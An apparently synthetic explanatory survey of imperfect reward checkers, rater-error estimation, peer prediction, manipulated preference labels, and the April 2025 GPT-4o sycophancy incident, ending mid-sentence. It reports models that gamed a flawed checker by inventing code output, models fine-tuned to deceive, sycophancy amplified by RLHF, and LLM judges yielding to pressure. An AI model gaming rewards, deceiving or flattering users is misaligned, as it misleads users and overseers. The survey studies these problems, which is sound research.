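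Errors do the most harm when they follow a rule that works on every problem. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two models on arithmetic with checkers that were wrong in known ways. Random errors only delayed learning, and so did rejecting correct answers in a common format. Even when the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved.

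Accepting wrong answers did more damage. When the checker accepted anything containing the word "Certainly", the models learned to include it and stopped improving early, because nearly every attempt earned a reward. When the word was "python", accuracy fell almost to zero because the models learned to write code they could not run and make up its output, which the checker accepted.

A checker's initial error rate didn't predict how much harm it did. One checker accepted answers that were slightly too high or too low, while another accepted such errors in only one direction. The second made fewer mistakes at first but did more harm, probably because it taught the models to err in that direction. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* found that corrections designed for random errors gave no significant improvement when the errors depended on the question.

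Egashira and colleagues also tried using a perfect checker for some of the training steps, much as a regulator might recheck some audits. Using it on one step in ten fixed most of the damage when learning had only stalled. With "python", accuracy still collapsed at that rate, and preventing the collapse required a perfect check every second step. In most cases, the models kept the habit that fooled the bad checker but also learned to solve the problem correctly.

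## Raters scored against each other

The perfect checker that repaired those training runs had every right answer, but often nobody does, and the analyst must rely on several people's labels for the same cases. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) addresses this problem for patient records, with a method that estimates how often each observer errs even when the patient's true response is unknown.

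### Estimating the raters and the answers together

Each rater in the model has an error table, which gives the chance of every possible answer for each true label. With two classes, the table comes down to the rater's two flip rates. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, show how to get from the tables to the true label of a case. If πₖ is the share of cases with true label k, and θⱼ(k, yⱼ) is the chance that rater j answers yⱼ when the true label is k, then

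P(Y* = k | y₁, y₂, …) = πₖ · θ₁(k, y₁) · θ₂(k, y₂) · … / (sum of the same product over all classes)

Suppose 40 per cent of plants are violators. At one plant, a rater who is right 95 per cent of the time reports a violation, and two raters who are right 60 per cent of the time report compliance. Multiplying the share of plants in each category by the probability of each rater's report gives 0.4 × 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.061 for a violation and 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.011 for compliance. The plant therefore has an 85 per cent chance of being a violator, although a majority vote would have cleared it.

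Since the error tables are also unknown, the method alternates between the tables and the labels:

1. Guess the true labels, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and count how often each rater departs from them. This gives the error tables and the share of each class.
3. Use the formula to recalculate the probability of each true label.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

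The ratings alone can't show which class is which. If we swap the two classes and reverse every error table, the model fits equally well but implies that every rater is usually wrong. Pullin and colleagues' software resolves this with a weak prior that a rater is right 60 per cent of the time.

Multiplying the raters' probabilities is valid only if their errors are independent once the true label is known. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this independence the model's key assumption and describes the model as a simplification that has proved very useful.

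### Three raters with the same bias

Suppose five inspectors, A to E, rate the same 1,000 plants. A and B make separate mistakes. C, D and E are lenient towards coal-burning plants and accurate about the others.

| Plants | Number | A and B | C, D and E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violators that burn gas | 200 | Each reports 90% of them | All report a violation |
| Violators that burn coal | 200 | Each reports 90% of them | All report compliance |
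| Compliant plants | 600 | Each wrongly reports 10% of them | All report compliance |

Inspectors A and B correctly label about 90 per cent of plants, and C, D and E about 80 per cent. But C, D and E always outvote A and B, so the first guess at the true labels is whatever those three reported. They therefore seem to make no mistakes, while A and B seem to raise false alarms at 30 per cent of compliant plants. The next round gives the same labels, so the procedure stops. It has missed every violator that burns coal and rated the three biased inspectors as perfect.

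Starting the procedure from the true error tables doesn't help. Nearly all the plants that A and B report but C, D and E clear are violators. The first round puts their chance of being violators at 87 per cent, but the next four rounds put it at 69, 39, 8 and 0.1 per cent. The estimates get worse because the model must fit the fact that C, D and E always agree. If each of them independently missed half of all violators, all three would agree on only a quarter of them. The model fits the record much better if it treats their shared answers as correct.

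If an analyst estimated the error tables from a trusted sample and then left them fixed, the formula would catch 162 of the 200 coal-burning violators, with six false alarms. Using trusted labels only to start the procedure is riskier. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used 400 human labels this way when combining two language models' classifications of code comments. It also used a prior that favoured accuracy, which would not protect against errors the models shared.

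### How many independent votes a panel has

Developers often use several language models as judges and trust an answer more when the judges agree. If ρ is the average correlation between the errors of n judges, the panel carries about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found 0.39 among nine, which makes them worth about 2.2. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1 per cent of the items, when independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole test.

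Choosing better judges may not eliminate shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models, and among models with the same developer or base architecture. Hossain and colleagues also found strongly correlated errors among accurate models from different providers. They recommend using trusted examples to choose the voting method, because errors common to most judges call for a different method from errors concentrated in a few.

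Agreement between raters can still be useful when they make different errors. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), consensus among different models was the best way to pick one of 12 candidate answers on every benchmark that was not already close to its ceiling. Consensus helped because the models' errors differed, and the errors they shared limited the gain.

### Paying raters to predict each other

Dawid and Skene's method works with whatever ratings it is given. Peer prediction is meant to improve the ratings themselves, by paying each rater according to how well their report predicts another rater's. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) give an example with a product that is equally likely to be good or bad. A rater has a good experience with 85 per cent of good products and 45 per cent of bad ones.

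Paying raters for agreement would encourage lying. After a bad experience, a rater should still expect the next person to have a good one with probability 0.54, so reporting "good" is more likely to match. Miller and colleagues' logarithmic rule pays

ln P(the other rater's report | this rater's report)

The organiser works out this probability. A report of "good" implies a 71 per cent chance that the other rater will say "good", and a report of "bad" implies 54 per cent. If the other rater is honest, a rater who had a bad experience and says so expects

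0.54 × ln 0.54 + 0.46 × ln 0.46 = −0.69

while saying "good" would bring

0.54 × ln 0.71 + 0.46 × ln 0.29 = −0.75

After a good experience, an honest report earns −0.60 and a lie earns −0.66. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. The organiser can add a constant to make the payments positive, and multiply them to compensate raters for careful work.

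The penalty for lying here is only about 0.06 points. The theory assumes that raters care only about the payment. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016) note in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* that this assumption excludes someone who wants to send customers to a particular restaurant. It also excludes a captured auditor, or an evaluator who misreports to steer a model, unless the payments outweigh what they gain by misreporting.

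### Equilibria that reveal nothing

Honest reporting is an equilibrium, but so is always saying "good". If everyone does that, each rater scores ln 0.71 = −0.34, and anyone who switches to "bad" scores ln 0.54 = −0.62. Honest raters average −0.63, so they would all score higher by agreeing to say "good" regardless of their experiences.

A rule by Dasgupta and Ghosh, which Shnayder and colleagues analyse, removes this temptation by using several cases. Two raters each gain 1 point if they agree on a case they both rated, and lose 1 point if the first rater's report on a second case matches the other's report on a third. Neither knows in advance which cases will be used for the gain and which for the loss. In one of Shnayder and colleagues' examples, honest raters both say "yes" to 40 per cent of cases and both say "no" to 30 per cent. They agree on 70 per cent of shared cases and would match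 on 50.5 per cent of unrelated ones, so they score 0.195 points each on average. If both always say "yes", they gain 1 point and lose 1 point every time, so they score 0.

If both raters swap "yes" and "no" throughout, they still earn 0.195, but this takes coordination and earns them nothing extra. Equilibria in which raters ignore what they see also remain. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) finds them unstable when the raters' signals follow a normal distribution, so raters who adjust their behaviour gradually would tend to move away from them.

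A harder problem arises when raters can all see something that is easy to observe but irrelevant to quality. Students grading essays could judge them by length. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that no rule based on reports alone can guarantee that honest reporting earns the highest score here, unless the organiser already knows how honest reports would be distributed. Suppose half the essays are long and both students pass exactly those. Their grades always match on a shared essay and match half the time on unrelated ones, so each student scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 without reading anything.

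A shared bias has the same effect. If we apply Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule to the five inspectors and average over all pairs, C, D and E earn 0.26 per case, while A and B earn 0.22. If A, an honest inspector, adopted the bias of C, D and E by clearing every coal plant, and judged the rest as they do, A's payment would rise to 0.29.

Gao and colleagues suggest a simpler scheme, which pays raters a fixed amount except when a trusted evaluator happens to check the case. The probability of a check has to be at least

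cost of careful work / extra reward for careful work when checked

If the effort of careful work is equivalent to losing 0.02 points, and careful work earns a rater 0.4 points more when somebody checks it, checking 5 per cent of cases is enough to make up for the effort. Gujarat's bonus for matching the back-checks worked in a similar way. Gao and colleagues prove that adding peer prediction would require at least as many checks, for every peer-prediction rule they knew of that works without advance knowledge of the reports. Payments for agreement give each rater a reason to stay with a lazy group, and the checks must then outweigh that reason.

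Gao and colleagues cite several experiments in which people reported truthfully under peer prediction and one in which they colluded on uninformative reports.

### Crediting an informed minority

Agreement-based methods can penalise someone who knows more than the others. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, addresses this by asking each person for an answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. An answer then earns

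ln (share of people who gave it / average share that people predicted)

where the average is a geometric mean. A second payment rewards accurate predictions.

Suppose 30 of 100 inspectors know that a plant has tampered with its gauge. They report a violation and expect 30 per cent of inspectors to do the same. The other 70 trust the gauge, report compliance, and expect only 10 per cent to report a violation. The geometric mean of the predictions is about 14 per cent, so reporting a violation receives a score of ln (0.30 / 0.14), or about 0.77. Reporting compliance receives about −0.18, because it is less common than the inspectors predicted.

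The organiser doesn't need to know in advance how opinions are distributed, but the respondents must start from the same beliefs and treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Gao and colleagues note that the guarantee requires an infinite number of respondents, though later versions work with small groups. Shnayder and colleagues doubt that such schemes are practical because people are bad at reasoning about probabilities.

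The method rewards sincere answers, whether or not they are correct. If the 30 inspectors had believed a false rumour about the gauge and known that few others had heard it, all the answers and predictions would have been the same, and the answer based on the rumour would have scored 0.77.

### Peer prediction for language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to language models. Several models, called participants, answer a question. Another model, the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer is before and after seeing a second participant's answer. The second participant earns

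ln P(first answer | second answer) − ln P(first answer)

If the second answer raises the expert's estimate from 10 to 20 per cent, its author scores 0.69. The expert never has to decide which answer is right. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, and the highest-scoring one, if all the models share the same prior beliefs. If their beliefs differ, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium when there are enough participants and experts from the same population.

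For their training experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then tried to restore its accuracy with 120,000 pairs of answers, training it to prefer the answer in each pair with the higher peer-prediction score. The scores came from SmolLM-135M, an expert with no special training and only 135 million parameters, compared with Llama's 8 billion. The questions covered 85 subjects, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

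This recovered most of the lost accuracy. Qiu and colleagues also tried having a judge model rate each answer directly. Peer prediction with the tiny expert did better than both a judge of the same size and one with 7 billion parameters.

Small experts also did well at detecting deception. Judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction worked even when the deceptive models were over 100 times the expert's size. Qiu and colleagues argue that a weak expert can't work out the answer alone, so it relies more on the other participant, and a misleading answer harms its prediction more.

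The advantage disappears with larger experts. Peer prediction scores had a correlation of 0.19 with the correctness of individual answers when the expert had 0.5 billion parameters, but −0.16 when it had 7 billion. A 7-billion-parameter judge reached 0.24. Across models and topics, the correlation between average score and accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

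### When the participants share their errors

Three of the four participants in the training experiment were honest, so the method might simply have rewarded answers that resembled the majority's. Qiu and colleagues tested this by varying the share of deceptive participants. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive participants scored lower than honest ones when they made up a quarter of the group, but higher when they made up half or three quarters. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, honest participants still scored higher when half the group was deceptive, but results were mixed when three quarters was.

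The experiments also used honest and deceptive versions of models from three families, so that the honest ones would not sound alike merely because they were copies of the same model. Small experts still did well, which is good evidence that the method detects more than similarity.

The theorem doesn't fully explain this success. If an expert's probabilities are perfectly consistent, two answers help predict each other by the same amount, so an honest and a deceptive model scored only on each other's answers should tie. Yet the 0.36-billion-parameter expert scored the honest one of two Qwen models higher on 80 per cent of questions. The method probably benefits from some inconsistency in weak experts' probabilities, which a different expert might not share. When the participants were larger Qwen models, one 3-billion-parameter expert scored the honest model higher on only 44 per cent of questions.

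These tests used models that were instructed to deceive, or that had learned during RLHF to mislead people. They didn't include a group that agreed on a lie, or honest models that had all learned the same false belief. Such models would predict each other's answers well, like the inspectors who cleared the coal plants. Qiu and colleagues say that their theorems cover only a participant who deceives alone, and that collusion needs further research.

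Models may often have enough separate knowledge for peer scores to work. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), 12 models scored one another on TruthfulQA, a set of questions with known answers. These scores had a correlation of 0.90 with accuracy, compared with 0.54 for the models' scores of themselves. But the models may have seen the questions in training, and the result doesn't extend to open-ended tasks where nobody has checked the answers. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing an expert by testing several on questions with known answers, so even their method needs a small trusted sample.

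## Preference labels shaped by interested parties

Peer prediction may not work on raters who care more about what a chatbot will tell other people than about their payment. They might want it to favour a political party or recommend a product. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that raters may be strategic or ideologically motivated, and that a platform's contracts affect who the raters are. Whoever collects the labels can also influence them by choosing who rates what. In the extreme case, deliberate poisoning, someone plants false labels to change how a model behaves.

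### What one dishonest rater can gain

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study raters who misreport their preferences to pull a model towards what they want. Each answer has measurable features, and a rater's satisfaction is a weighted sum of them. The developer estimates each rater's weights from their comparisons of answers, then trains the model to maximise average satisfaction. A dishonest rater compares answers using weights other than their true ones.

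Their simplest example has two raters and two possible answers. The first rater cares only about one feature, detail, and the second only about another, warmth.

| Answer | Detail | Warmth | Total satisfaction, both honest | Total if the first rater claims to dislike warmth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Blunt | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If both raters are honest, the model gives the balanced answer and each rater gets 0.5. If the first rater pretends to dislike warmth, the model gives the blunt answer. The first rater then gets 0.75 and the second gets nothing.

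The damage can be much worse with more raters. Suppose ten raters each give accuracy a weight of 0.1, and an eleventh wants the model to mention a product. One answer scores 0.9 on accuracy. Another scores 0 on accuracy, 0.01 on mentioning the product, and 1 on emojis, which nobody cares about. If the eleventh rater claims to give emojis a weight of 1, the second answer appears to be worth 1 and the first only 0.9, so the model gives the second. True total satisfaction falls from 0.9 to 0.01.

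One rater can outvote ten because the method gives more weight to stronger preferences. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people with stronger preferences choose more consistently, so a rater can exaggerate a preference by choosing more consistently than their true preference would lead them to.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that manipulation can cause nearly total losses in one method for combining raters with different tastes, and that a second such method is also open to manipulation. Ordinary RLHF pools all the labels instead of estimating each rater's weights. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show that under similar assumptions, a model trained on pooled labels has the same average effect as drawing a rater at random for each question and following their choice. Raters who already pick their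 favourite every time then gain nothing by lying. A rater who would honestly pick an answer 60 per cent of the time can still gain by always picking it, but if they supply 1 per cent of the labels, the model gives that answer only 0.4 percentage points more often. A large organised group could have a bigger effect, as could one rater on a close question if the developer trains the chatbot to give the winning answer every time.

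### The price of removing the incentive

A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any strategyproof method can end up with as little as 1/k of the best achievable satisfaction, however much data it has.

The proof turns the problem into an election and uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. If at least three candidates can win, the only voting rule that nobody can manipulate is one in which a single voter decides. Letting the rule use chance adds little, because it must then be a lottery over rules in which a single voter decides and rules that always choose between the same two candidates.

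Suppose each of five raters has a different favourite answer, worth 1 to that rater and nothing to the others. A sixth answer is worth 0.99 to each of them, or 4.95 in total, while each favourite is worth only 1 in total. A rule that can only choose between two fixed answers does badly whenever both are poor.

Real disagreements may be milder than this worst case. Wojtowicz and colleagues simulated a random dictatorship, which follows one randomly chosen person's preferences, using four datasets of people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. In theory, the method's welfare loss has no limit if most people weakly prefer something that a few strongly oppose. That pattern did not arise in the four datasets, and the method lost only a limited fraction of the best achievable welfare. In the chatbot data, though, some people ended up worse off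 than if the model had chosen at random.

### Taking the median

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that takes the median of the raters' weights on each feature. Suppose five raters' weights on warmth are −2, −1, −0.5, 1 and 1.5. The average is −0.2, so a developer using averages would make the chatbot colder. If the rater with a weight of 1 claims 5 instead, the average rises to 0.6 and the chatbot becomes warmer. The median is −0.5 in both cases. That rater could change the median only by claiming to dislike warmth, which would lower it rather than raise it.

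The developer must estimate each rater's weights from a limited number of labels, so the method allows a margin of error around them. It then picks the model that does best under the least favourable weights within those margins. A small incentive to lie remains, but the upper limit on the gain from lying halves when each rater supplies four times as many labels.

The guarantee holds only if the developer can adjust each feature independently. The example with two raters violates this condition because the more detailed answer is also the colder one. If an answer could be both detailed and warm, the first rater would have no reason to lie about warmth. Real answers often involve such trade-offs (a long answer can't also be brief), so the guarantee doesn't cover many situations where people would want to lie.

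According to Kleine Buening and colleagues, the method approaches the best model as raters and labels increase, but this requires the median weight to approach the average. If 60 raters in 100 mildly dislike a feature and 40 badly need it, the median reflects the dislike of the 60, and adding more raters in the same proportions won't change that. Doubling the number of raters also means collecting four times as many labels from each to keep the same limit on the estimation error.

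### Steering a model with honest answers

A collector of preference labels can bias the record even if every rater is honest. In *Feedback Gerrymandering*, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) imagine an organisation that asks people whether a chatbot's answers are safe. Nobody has time to judge every answer, so a collector decides which answers each person judges.

In their example, Alice is more likely than Bob to call health answers unsafe, and Bob is more likely than Alice to call political answers unsafe. Suppose each flags 80 per cent of answers on the topic they are strict about and 20 per cent on the other. If Alice judges a political answer and Bob judges a health answer, each answer has a 20 per cent chance of being recorded as unsafe. If they swap, each answer has an 80 per cent chance. In both cases, each person judges one answer honestly, and each answer gets one judgment. If both people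 judged both answers, an average of 50 per cent of the judgments would be "unsafe".

The collector in Liu and colleagues' experiments must keep each person's workload and the number of judgments per item fixed, as well as each item's demographic mix in the chatbot data. An algorithm predicts how each person would judge each new item, using everyone's past judgments and how far that person departed from the general view on similar items. It then finds the permitted assignment with the most or fewest predicted "unsafe" judgments. General strictness doesn't help the collector, because someone who is strict about everything raises the total by the same amount whichever items they judge. The collector can exploit only differences that depend on the content, like those between Alice and Bob.

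### How far the assignments moved the models

Liu and colleagues simulated this with existing datasets in which each person had judged many items, so they could reveal only the judgments that an assignment would have collected. From one release of DICES, a dataset of chatbot safety judgments, they made two splits with 104 people, each of whom judged three of 104 training items. From a larger release with 144 people, they made two designs that collected 432 and 1,296 judgments. They trained a small language model on the average judgment for each item, then counted how many new items it flagged as unsafe. For comparison, they trained models on neutral assignments, which met the same conditions but ignored past judgments.

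| DICES design | Judgments collected | Change in items flagged, against six neutral assignments (95% interval) | Change against the original two |
|---|---|---|---|
| First split | 312 | +63.1 points (48.5 to 76.7) | +56.7 |
| Second split | 312 | +5.0 (0.1 to 12.7) | +5.0 |
| Larger release, fewer judgments | 432 | +8.9 (5.0 to 13.1) | +9.6 |
| Larger release, more judgments | 1,296 | +6.1 (−2.6 to 14.1) | −5.5 |

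The 63-point change is not typical. In that split, the steered assignment produced 137 "unsafe" judgments out of 312, compared with about 108 under neutral assignments. In the second split, the numbers were 120 and 98. The judgments changed by similar amounts in both splits, but many of the first model's scores were probably close to the cut-off for flagging an item. That model was also unstable without steering. One of the original neutral assignments produced models that flagged nothing, while the other produced models that flagged 31 per cent of items on average.

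The second split's result is borderline, and a different statistical test gives p = 0.096. In the design with 1,296 judgments, the estimate changed sign mainly because the researchers used different neutral assignments for comparison. Models trained on those assignments disagreed with each other on about 13 per cent of items, so that design provides no clear evidence of steering.

The other dataset, Road, gives smaller but more consistent results. It contains 48 people's ratings of how hazardous driving videos looked. With three ratings per video, steering upwards raised an image model's scores by 3.6 points out of 100 and increased the share of videos it marked as highly hazardous by 12.5 percentage points. Steering downwards lowered the scores by 3.5 points and the share by 9.5 percentage points.

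Two controls support the explanation that the collector exploits personal reactions to particular content. In the first, the algorithm used another person's history to choose each rater's videos, and steering was much less effective. In the second, Liu and colleagues kept each person's past departures from the general view but shuffled them among videos. The gap between the upward and downward models fell from 7.0 points to about zero.

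Honest judgments also limit what a collector can do. If every eligible rater thinks an answer is safe, the collector can't get it labeled unsafe by choosing who rates it. Liu and colleagues tested 120 changes to the DICES record and found that 29 could not be made by reassigning raters alone.

### Limiting the collector's choices

The clearest remedy was to set half of the assignments by a rule that ignores judgments and let the collector choose the rest. On Road, this reduced the gap between the upward and downward models from 7.0 to 2.8 points for one image model and from 9.0 to 3.5 for another. It required no extra ratings, but Liu and colleagues did not test it on the chatbot data.

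Requiring each person to judge a set number of items from each content group was less reliable. It reduced the gap on Road but showed no clear benefit on the chatbot data. Such a rule helps only if the groups match the topics people disagree on.

Limiting the collector's access to past ratings could also help. On Road, the gap was 2.3 points when the collector could link 16 past ratings to each person, 4.9 with 64 and 7.0 with all 288. An organisation could give its collector anonymous totals instead of named histories.

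A separate set of ratings can correct some of the damage afterwards. Liu and colleagues used Road's independent ratings of 192 other videos to shift and rescale each model's scores. After that, steering no longer had a clear effect on the share of videos marked as highly hazardous. But rescaling doesn't change how a model ranks cases, and in both designs from the larger DICES release, the steered models were worse at ranking unsafe items above safe ones.

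### Whether ordinary checks would notice

Raters asked to confirm their choices may not notice that someone has changed them. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between pairs of chatbot answers and explain some of their choices. In four of each person's 20 trials, the page asking for an explanation presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They failed to object in 91 per cent of these trials, an effect known as choice blindness. One person praised the accuracy of a swapped answer that called Lucifer a planet.

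The page showed only one answer, so raters might notice more swaps if they saw both. Some may also have noticed a swap and said nothing. Including responses to a questionnaire at the end, 40 per cent of raters showed some awareness of the swaps. But those who described the swap afterwards had still missed most of their own swaps, and a developer normally sees only the recorded choice.

Wu then flipped different shares of the labels in a public dataset of 160,800 comparisons and trained reward models on the results. Flipping 16 per cent of the labels halved the average score difference between preferred and rejected answers for a small model, while a larger model required 33 per cent. Accuracy, the share of unaltered test pairs that a model ranked correctly, barely changed. With 10 per cent of labels flipped, the small model's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points.

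The Bradley-Terry formula explains how this can happen. Suppose evaluators prefer answer A to answer B 73 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a one-point lead in reward. Flipping a random fifth of the labels lowers A's share to 64 per cent and its lead to 0.57 points. The reward model still ranks A first, so its accuracy is unchanged, but the smaller lead has less influence on the chatbot relative to the penalty for departing from its starting version.

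To test the effect on final answers, Wu used the corrupted reward models to pick the best of up to 64 candidates and scored the winners with a clean model. The benefit of picking shrank as corruption increased and disappeared when half the labels were flipped, because the labels then contained no information. Even then, the corrupted model's scores for its chosen answers rose with the number of candidates, so a developer who relied on those scores would have seen what looked like steady improvement.

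Corrupting close calls did far more damage than corrupting clear ones. But in classification tests by Oyen and colleagues, errors on the clearest cases did the most harm, so neither result is a safe general rule.

Flipping labels at random is also a poor way to simulate the influence of an interested party. If a group of raters favours one kind of answer throughout, the labels the developer sets aside for testing will contain the same bias, so a reward model that has learned the bias will score well on the test. Wu could detect even 10 per cent corruption by comparing several trained models or using a clean reference, but developers often have neither.

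Interested parties can also influence labels when language models replace people. Wu tested 15 models, including older ones such as GPT-4o-mini, as judges of the same kind of answers. Most objected when told they had made a choice they hadn't. But when the experimenter said the other answer was much better and asked them to reconsider, the typical model switched to it 91 per cent of the time.

### Inconsistent raters lean one way

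Developers often remove unreliable raters to improve their data, but this can also change the verdicts. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for raters who scored the same or similar content differently. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions.

In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests were, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores that were on average 13 points lower, on a 100-point scale, than those of the more consistent half. Removing the highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of requests. A developer could therefore keep these raters to get a more permissive chatbot or drop them to get a stricter one, and either choice would look like ordinary quality control.

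Consistent raters aren't necessarily right. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which could account for part of the pattern. Demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted who would be inconsistent, so developers can't easily screen for inconsistent raters in advance. Ghafouri and colleagues, who reported this result, also leave open whether removing those raters produces a better reward model.

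Raters' working conditions might also push them in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who work under prolonged stress may come to prefer different answers. They propose ways to test this but have no results yet. They also note that the RLHF data available to researchers often lack rater IDs and records of how tasks were assigned. Without those, an outsider can't check whether a few raters pushed the model in one direction or whether a collector chose raters for how they would answer.

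## Chatbots trained on human approval

A chatbot trained on people's ratings also influences those ratings, because it writes the answers that people rate. If people tend to approve of flattery, training on their approval makes flattery more common, even if nobody wanted a flattering chatbot. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency to affirm a user's beliefs even when they are false or unwise.

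### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

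Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. A candid reply scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.2 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. The candid reply wins on the main signal alone, but if the developer adds the two scores together, the flattering reply wins by 1.5 to 1.2.

The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. OpenAI initially said that each change had looked beneficial alone but that the changes may have contributed to the problem in combination. It published no comparison of versions with and without the thumbs signal, so we don't know how much of the flattery that signal caused.

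OpenAI had checked the model in several ways before releasing it:

- Automated tests of its skills and behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.
- Safety tests mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

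OpenAI went ahead because of the users' reaction, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured approval, which the training had just rewarded. The expert testers' judgments were closer to a trusted sample because their job was to compare the model's behaviour with OpenAI's written principles, whether or not they enjoyed the conversation.

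By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to let users choose between personalities. In the longer account, it promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat problems such as deception or a bad personality as reasons to block it, even when user trials looked good. It also said it would give more weight to expert testers' impressions, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates.

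The changes to the release process address the failure more directly than the promise about long-term satisfaction. A user may stay satisfied for months after the chatbot persuades them to pursue a bad plan, and some users may never find out that the advice was poor.

### How a small bias in the labels grows

Training can make a chatbot agree with users more often than evaluators would choose agreement. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain this with the usual RLHF objective, in which a penalty τ holds the chatbot close to its starting version. If training works perfectly, it multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/τ), where r is the answer's score, and then rescales the results to add up to one. When a user has a false belief, this gives

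odds of agreeing after training = odds before × M₁ / M₀

where M₁ is the average of e^(r/τ) over answers that agree with the user, and M₀ is the same average over answers that correct the user.

Suppose the starting model agrees with a false belief 20 per cent of the time, and evaluators prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one 73 per cent of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, agreeing answers then score one point higher. Training raises the rate of agreement to 40 per cent when τ is 1, 65 per cent when τ is 0.5, and 93 per cent when τ is 0.25. The labels are the same in all three cases, but lowering τ weakens the penalty, so the bias in the labels has a larger effect on the chatbot.

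The effect is much smaller if the starting model rarely agrees with the false belief. If it agrees only 1 per cent of the time, training with τ equal to 1 raises this to just under 3 per cent.

Training can make a chatbot agree with users more often even when correcting them scores higher on average. Suppose every correcting answer scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth scores 4. With τ at 10, training lowers the rate of agreement from 20 to 19 per cent, but with τ at 1 it raises the rate to 37 per cent, because a lower τ gives more weight to the rare agreeing answers with very high scores.

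How strongly evaluators prefer one answer also matters. Suppose they choose the agreeing answer 60 per cent of the time in nine-tenths of comparisons, but only 1 per cent of the time in the remaining tenth, where the flattery is blatant. They choose agreement in 54 per cent of all comparisons, yet the reward model gives correcting answers a slightly higher average score. A developer who only counted how often evaluators chose agreement would expect training to increase sycophancy, but training under a strong penalty would slightly reduce it.

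Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions with known answers. They added a wrong belief to each prompt, for example by having the user suggest an incorrect answer, and generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts.

They then had an ordinary chatbot write several replies to each prompt and picked the highest-scoring one. On prompts where agreement had scored higher, choosing from more replies made the chosen one more likely to agree with the user. On the other prompts, it made a correction more likely. The same training pressure can therefore make a chatbot more truthful on some questions and more sycophantic on others, and an average over all questions could hide the increase in sycophancy.

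Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite work by Perez and others in which larger models tended to be more sycophantic.

A developer could subtract a penalty λ from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues prove that the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

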